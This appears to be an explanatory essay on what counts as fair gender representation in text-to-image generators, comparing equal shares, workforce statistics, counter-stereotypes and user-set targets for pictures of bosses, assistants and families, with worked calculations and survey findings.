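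The main objection is that equal shares can misinform. Women hold 8.5% of construction management jobs in the United States, so a balanced set of pictures would badly mislead a reader who took it as evidence about that industry. Equal shares therefore suit pictures that show who could do a job, such as those in a careers leaflet, better than pictures that illustrate a report on who does it now. It is also unclear how the standard would include non-binary people, since equal shares would then mean a third for each group, which few people seem to propose.

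Giving men and women equal chances in each role also doesn't determine who appears with whom. A generator could do this and never draw a man with a woman. Anyone who objects to that needs a further rule, such as showing all four pairings equally often.

### Matching the current workforce

The alternative that researchers use most often is proportional representation, in which women appear in a role as often as they hold it in reality. Anyone can check this target against a public source, but meeting it is demanding. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* cites a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percentage points of US workforce figures. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, the share of women in images from four Stable Diffusion models averaged 20 to 31 points below those figures, so matching the workforce would have required many more women. Both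 results come from images that each show one person.

The difficulty is choosing the statistic. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that women were 33.0% of chief executives in 2025, while *Newer Is Not Fairer* used the 2023 figure of 31%. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) instead mentions the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, where women are about 10% of CEOs. The Bureau's category covers 1.8 million people, nearly all of whom run much smaller organizations. A user who types "a CEO" could mean the head of either a Fortune 500 company or a smaller organization.

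Other job titles are just as ambiguous. *Newer Is Not Fairer* notes that women are about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, and "a cleaner" could be any of these. "A scientist" could be a physicist (about 20% women) or a psychologist (about 75%). The Bureau also has no category for babysitters. All these figures are for the US, but people use the same generators in countries with very different workforces.

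Labour statistics can also help judge a skew in rank. The table uses the Bureau's figures for 2025 to compare women's share of managers in seven fields with their share of the other workers in those fields. The last column gives the SS a generator would have if it copied both shares.

| Field | Women among managers | Women among other workers | SS if copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 33.2% | 47.4% | 14.2 |
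| Architecture and engineering | 10.8% | 19.3% | 8.5 |
| Education | 66.4% | 74.4% | 8.0 |
| Computing | 25.1% | 27.5% | 2.4 |
| Health care | 75.3% | 75.3% | 0.0 |
| Human resources | 79.6% | 78.3% | −1.3 |
| Construction | 8.5% | 4.3% | −4.2 |

DALL-E 3 scored 19 for pairs of senior and junior colleagues, higher than any of these. Its pictures of two people with different jobs are easier to defend as a reflection of the workforce, because Wan and Chang found that women's share of each job in them broadly followed labour statistics.

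The comparison for rank is rough because DALL-E 3's score has a margin of error of about 14 points and the test's senior titles included CEOs as well as managers. Also, many of the "other workers" are engineers, teachers or doctors, who are rarely assistants. Still, the figures suggest that women's shares differ much more between fields than between managers and workers in the same field, so a generator that makes most bosses men in every field doesn't match the US workforce.

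### Why two shares do not determine the pairs

Labour statistics give women's share of each job, but a picture of two people also shows who works with whom. Suppose that 30% of CEOs and 85% of assistants are women. If an assistant's gender had nothing to do with the CEO's, the probabilities would be

male CEO with female assistant = 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5%

female CEO with male assistant = 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%

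Real CEOs and assistants may not pair up at random. Women who run companies may be more common in industries where most assistants are also women, for example. Let x be the percentage of pairs with a male CEO and a female assistant. The two shares then fix the rest:

two men = 70 − x

two women = 85 − x

female CEO with male assistant = x − 55

None of these can be negative, so x must lie between 55 and 70. The table shows both limits and the result for independent genders.

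| Pairing of the same people | Male CEO, female assistant | Female CEO, male assistant | Two men | Two women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As few mixed pairs as possible | 55% | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Independent genders | 59.5% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| As many mixed pairs as possible | 70% | 15% | 0% | 15% |

Every row matches the workforce figures exactly. A generator that followed the top row would never show a woman with a male assistant, while one that followed the bottom row would do so in 15 of every 100 pictures. All three rows also have an SS of 55, because the score is men's share of CEOs minus men's share of assistants (70 − 15).

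That is higher than DALL-E 3's score of 47 for pairs with different jobs, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a generator exaggerates the imbalance in the workforce. To test for exaggeration, an auditor has to calculate the reference distribution's score and compare the generator's score with it.

Official figures give this pair an SS of 37.5, which is lower than the score from the invented figures. In 2025, women were 33.0% of chief executives and 70.5% of office and administrative support workers. If the CEO's gender were independent of the assistant's, 47% of pairs would have a male CEO and a female assistant, and 10% would have the reverse. Depending on how the genders are paired, the first share could be anywhere from 37.5% to 67%, and the second from 0 to 29.5%. Office support is a broad category, so the figures for executive assistants alone may differ. Using the Fortune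 500 figure for chief executives instead of the Bureau's would raise the SS to 60.5.

The Bureau's tables can't narrow these ranges because they count people by occupation and don't show which assistant works for which boss. Company records of who reports to whom could narrow them. Without such data, an auditor can use labour statistics to test the share of women in each role, but not whether the pairings are realistic.

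### What statistics can say about families

For housework and childcare, the nearest equivalent to employment figures is a time-use survey, in which people report everything they did on one day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) interviewed about 6,100 people in 2025. On an average day, 87% of women and 75% of men did some household activity, a category that includes cooking, cleaning, lawn care and repairs. Including those who did none, women averaged 2.4 hours a day and men 1.6.

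A generator could match either result. If each picture represents a person who did some housework on a given day, women should appear in about 54% of pictures with one adult. If it represents a randomly chosen minute of housework, they should appear in about 60%. Both figures assume equal numbers of women and men. There is a similar difference in caring for other household members. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026), 25% of women and 19% of men did some on an average day, so women were about 57% of the carers, but they accounted for about 63% of the time spent on care.

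The right reference also depends on the task. In homes with a child under six, women spent 1.3 hours a day on physical care such as feeding and bathing, and men spent 38 minutes, so women did about two thirds of it. The gap is also wider for some chores than for household activities as a whole. *Beyond Text* (Pessin and Munger, 2026) cites research showing that married women in the United States spend more than twice as much time as men on cleaning and laundry. A reference for "a person doing housework" would therefore be wrong for both laundry and lawn care.

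Like employment data, time-use data don't show how roles are divided within a pair. Interviewers question only one person per household. They ask who else was in the room but not what those people were doing, so the data can't show how often a husband cooks while his wife looks after the children. Interviewers also record only the person's main activity at any moment, except that they record care of children under 13 even when it is done alongside something else. A government shutdown interrupted the interviews for six weeks in late 2025, and the Bureau cannot say how much this changed the results.

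Counts of household types can help decide who should appear in a picture of "a family", because they show how many families have two parents, one parent or a grandparent at home. They don't measure who does what in the household, so a generator could match them perfectly and still make the mother cook in every picture. Counts of couples who live together also leave out couples who live apart.

Each standard has a weakness when applied to same-sex couples. Under proportional representation, if 2% of couples in a country were same-sex (an invented figure), a user who generated four pictures of "a couple" would have only about an 8% chance of seeing a same-sex couple. If each partner were equally likely to be a man or a woman, the share of same-sex couples could still be anything from 0 to 100%. Showing all four pairings equally often would make half of all couples same-sex.

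It therefore helps to decide separately which couples appear and how men and women share the work in mixed-sex couples. A developer could reasonably use a different standard for each, for example by setting a minimum share of same-sex couples while making the man and the woman in mixed-sex couples equally likely to be shown cooking.

### Deliberate counter-stereotypes

A generator could also overrepresent women as CEOs and men as assistants. Richter and colleagues cite Friedrich and colleagues, the developers of Fair Diffusion, who argue that temporarily overrepresenting a group, for instance in advertisements, can make people more aware of discrimination. This argument is strongest if the aim is to offset what viewers see elsewhere, because ten balanced pictures won't make up for the hundreds of male bosses someone has already seen.

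To apply this standard, a developer has to know which gender people in a given country associate with a job, because a picture that defies expectations in one place may confirm them in another. Since the standard is meant to be temporary, the developer also needs a way to decide when to stop applying it. A campaign designer can choose the country, the audience and the dates, so the approach suits a campaign better than the default setting of a worldwide product.

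How an auditor judges a correction also depends on the standard. The fairness instruction pushed DALL-E 3's score for rank below zero, which overshoots if the target is equal chances, but a negative score is the goal under a policy of counter-stereotypes.

### When the prompt has a factual answer

In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people after it had depicted German soldiers in 1943 as racially diverse. Richter and colleagues attribute these pictures to a policy of overrepresenting women and minorities. The best-known errors concerned race, but a rule about gender could fail in the same way. An accurate image for the prompt "A US president and a secretary in the White House in 1950" shows a male president, regardless of which distribution of roles is considered fair.

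A factual prompt can also require more women than an equal split would give. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a programmer for ENIAC, a 1940s computer whose six well-known programmers were all women. Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly drew men. Applying Fair Diffusion removed more than 90% of the gap between the model's images and an even split, but only about half of the gap between them and the paper's historical reference, the top 100 Google Images results, most of which showed women.

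Image search is a convenient reference, but it is biased and is not a historical record. The example still shows why the target has to depend on the prompt. Jung and colleagues also mention athletes at the 2022 FIFA World Cup. This was a men's tournament, so a generator should not be penalized for drawing no women. The standards in this dispute apply to prompts that leave gender open, such as "a boss and an employee in a modern office". When a prompt names a real event or states a person's gender, the image should match that event or gender.

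### What 719 Americans preferred

Richter and colleagues surveyed 719 people in the United States, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated the make-up of various groups, such as how many of ten firefighters are men. Six of these questions were relevant to the study, and the other nine disguised its purpose. Each participant then looked at 11 AI-generated images of ten people from one category, such as CEOs, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and said which image was appropriate.

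The table combines the published response patterns. "Majority gender" means men for CEOs, firefighters, terrorists and thieves, and women for nurses and kindergartners (apparently meaning kindergarten teachers). Rows don't add up to 100% because the researchers left out people who saw no majority or named the wrong gender as the majority.

| Category | Average estimate of men's share | Preferred share equal to own estimate | Wanted fewer of the majority gender | Wanted more of the majority gender |
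|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 80% | 18% | 64% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 28% | 37% |
| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 50% | 18% |
| Kindergartner | 21% | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 39% | 32% |
| Thief | 73% | 26% | 30% | 31% |

Richter and colleagues conclude that users want images to reflect reality as they see it. On average, people who thought a category had 10 points more men wanted about 7 points more men in the images. That difference falls to 4.5 points after accounting for whether the category is mostly male and whether people disapprove of it. Only 5% of all participants chose an even split when they believed the real split was uneven, and 12% wanted the minority gender to outnumber the majority. Women and men answered similarly, as did people with high and low scores on a scale of sexist attitudes.

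Only 26% of participants matched their own estimate exactly. Richter and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because many others missed by only 10 points and may have forgotten their earlier answer. Another 14% wanted everyone in the picture to have the majority gender, perhaps because they preferred a typical example of the category to an accurate sample.

CEOs are the clearest exception and the category most closely related to rank. Nearly two thirds of participants wanted fewer men than they believed there were. The average preference was about 66% men, which was 14 points below the average estimate and, by coincidence, almost exactly the official share of 67%. For nurses, participants estimated that about 76% were women but wanted roughly 65%, which is further from the official figure. Women were 87% of registered nurses in the 2023 statistics that *Newer Is Not Fairer* used. For terrorists,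 the average preference was also significantly closer to an even split than the average estimate was. The two averages did not differ significantly for the remaining three categories.

A developer could not satisfy these users simply by copying labour statistics, because the users' idea of reality was often wrong. The study also provides little evidence about roles, because everyone in a picture belonged to the same category. A single picture of ten people can show a ratio such as seven to three, but with two people in different jobs, any ratio has to hold across many pictures, and a user may see only one. Nobody seems to have asked people which pairings of a boss and an assistant they would consider appropriate.

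### Targets set by the user

Another option is to let users choose. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a tool in which the user selects equal shares, the statistics for a particular country or the world, or a custom target. For statistical targets, a language model looks up the proportions and records its sources and its confidence. It then writes a separate prompt for each group, and the tool divides the images between these prompts. For a group with target share q and a total of N images, it generates about q × N. The score is

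alignment error = Σ (p_i − q_i)²

where p_i is the share of group i in the finished images and q_i is its target share. An error of 0 means the images hit the target, whatever the target was.

The tests measured skin tone in single-person portraits, with equal shares as the target. The error fell by 69% to 91% on average, depending on the image model. The researchers give examples for gender but no scores.

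The method would suit pairs well in principle. A user who wanted all four pairings equally often could ask for 200 pictures, and the tool would request 50 with a female CEO and a male assistant, 50 with the reverse, 50 with two women and 50 with two men. This sets the pairings directly, which a rule about each job cannot do. The method would work only if the image model gave each person the requested gender, and Nizam and Davis did not test that with two people.

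A user-set target can match the user's country, year and purpose. But most people who want one picture for a slide will never open a fairness menu, so the developer still has to choose a default. Nizam and Davis's experiments used global statistics as the default where these existed. The tool can also produce unfair distributions on request. In a stress test with a target of 80% Black people for high-status jobs, 86% of the pictures had the darkest skin tone. An employer could use the same control to produce only male managers. Nizam and Davis acknowledge this risk and say that any target is a value judgement.

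Jung and colleagues' measure, Multi-Group Proportional Representation (MPR), also works with any reference distribution. It finds the group for which the images differ most from the reference:

MPR = max over c of | average of c in the images − average of c in the reference |

Here c is a rule that gives each picture a value of +1 or −1, for example +1 if the CEO is a woman and −1 if not. The auditor decides how many characteristics a rule may combine. Jung and colleagues applied this to the gender, age and race of one person, but the characteristics could also be the genders of two people.

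Suppose all four pairings are equally common in the reference, but a generator always draws one man and one woman, with each equally likely to be the CEO. If a rule may use only one person's gender, every average is 0 in both the images and the reference, so MPR is 0 and the generator appears to match the reference perfectly. If a rule may use both people's genders, it can assign +1 to mixed pairs and −1 to same-gender pairs. The average is then 1 in the images and 0 in the reference, so MPR is 1. Audits of pairs should therefore allow rules that combine both people's genders, which requires a reference that specifies how often each pairing occurs.

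### Do the pictures change what viewers believe?

The case for equal shares or counter-stereotypes is stronger if pictures influence beliefs. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues tested this in *Online images amplify gender bias* (*Nature*, 2024). Participants searched Google for either images or written descriptions of occupations, and those who searched for images had more gender-biased beliefs about them afterward. The pictures were ordinary search results, not AI-generated scenes.

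AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) found in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* that seeing a diverse set of AI-generated faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases and seeing a non-diverse set increased them, whether or not the pictures were labelled as AI-generated. This is closer to the question, but pictures of faces do not show one person managing or helping another.

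Pessin and Munger's experiment measured viewers' existing expectations about who is responsible for cleaning in a married couple. They used Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 to make pictures of tidy and messy rooms and of the people who lived there. Each of 2,994 Americans saw five combinations of a room and a person, learned whether the person and their spouse had jobs, and said who was mainly responsible for cleaning. The spouse was always of the other gender and was never pictured.

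Respondents gave women more responsibility than men, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. By comparison, having a full-time job lowered a person's responsibility by about one point. Most of the gender difference came from couples in which both partners worked full time. The occupant's gender did not affect how messy the room seemed or how harshly respondents expected a visitor to judge the occupant.

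The experiment suggests a limit on what a balanced generator can achieve. Viewers may look at a couple in an untidy kitchen and assume that the woman will clean it, even if she and the man are doing the same thing. The experiment doesn't show that pictures create such expectations, because nobody measured respondents' beliefs before and after.

None of these studies tested whether repeatedly seeing male bosses with female assistants changes beliefs about who should lead. An experiment could show each person a set of pairs with an SS of 0, 40 or 80, with the same numbers of men and women in every set, then ask them to choose a leader for a mixed team. It should also ask them to estimate how many real CEOs are women. Balanced pictures could make people less biased but also hide the real inequality by leading them to think that women already run half of all companies.

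### Questions of fact and questions of value

Some parts of the dispute are factual. Surveys can show how many CEOs are women and, with the right records, how often they have male assistants. Audits can measure how far a generator's output is from a stated target, and experiments can measure how its pictures affect viewers. If pictures did not affect beliefs, much of the case for counter-stereotypical images would disappear, although some people would still object to never seeing anyone like themselves in charge.

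Other parts of the question would remain even with perfect data. Somebody has to decide whether a picture of "a CEO and an assistant" should describe the present or show what is possible, which country's present to use, and how much accuracy to give up for a good effect on viewers. Evidence that 719 Americans prefer familiar proportions is relevant to those decisions, but Richter and colleagues themselves say it doesn't determine what is ethically right.

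An auditor can avoid imposing one definition of "unbiased" by naming the reference distribution and publishing how often each pairing occurred. Readers who prefer a different distribution can then recalculate the result.

The standards also agree in some cases. If a user asks for a female CEO with a male assistant, the generator should draw that as reliably as the reverse. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* calls this equal quality performance parity, and it can be judged without deciding what share of women is right. All of the general standards also reject a generator that draws a male CEO with a female assistant every time. Under the official figures used above, that pairing would make up only 67% of pictures even if every male CEO had a female assistant.
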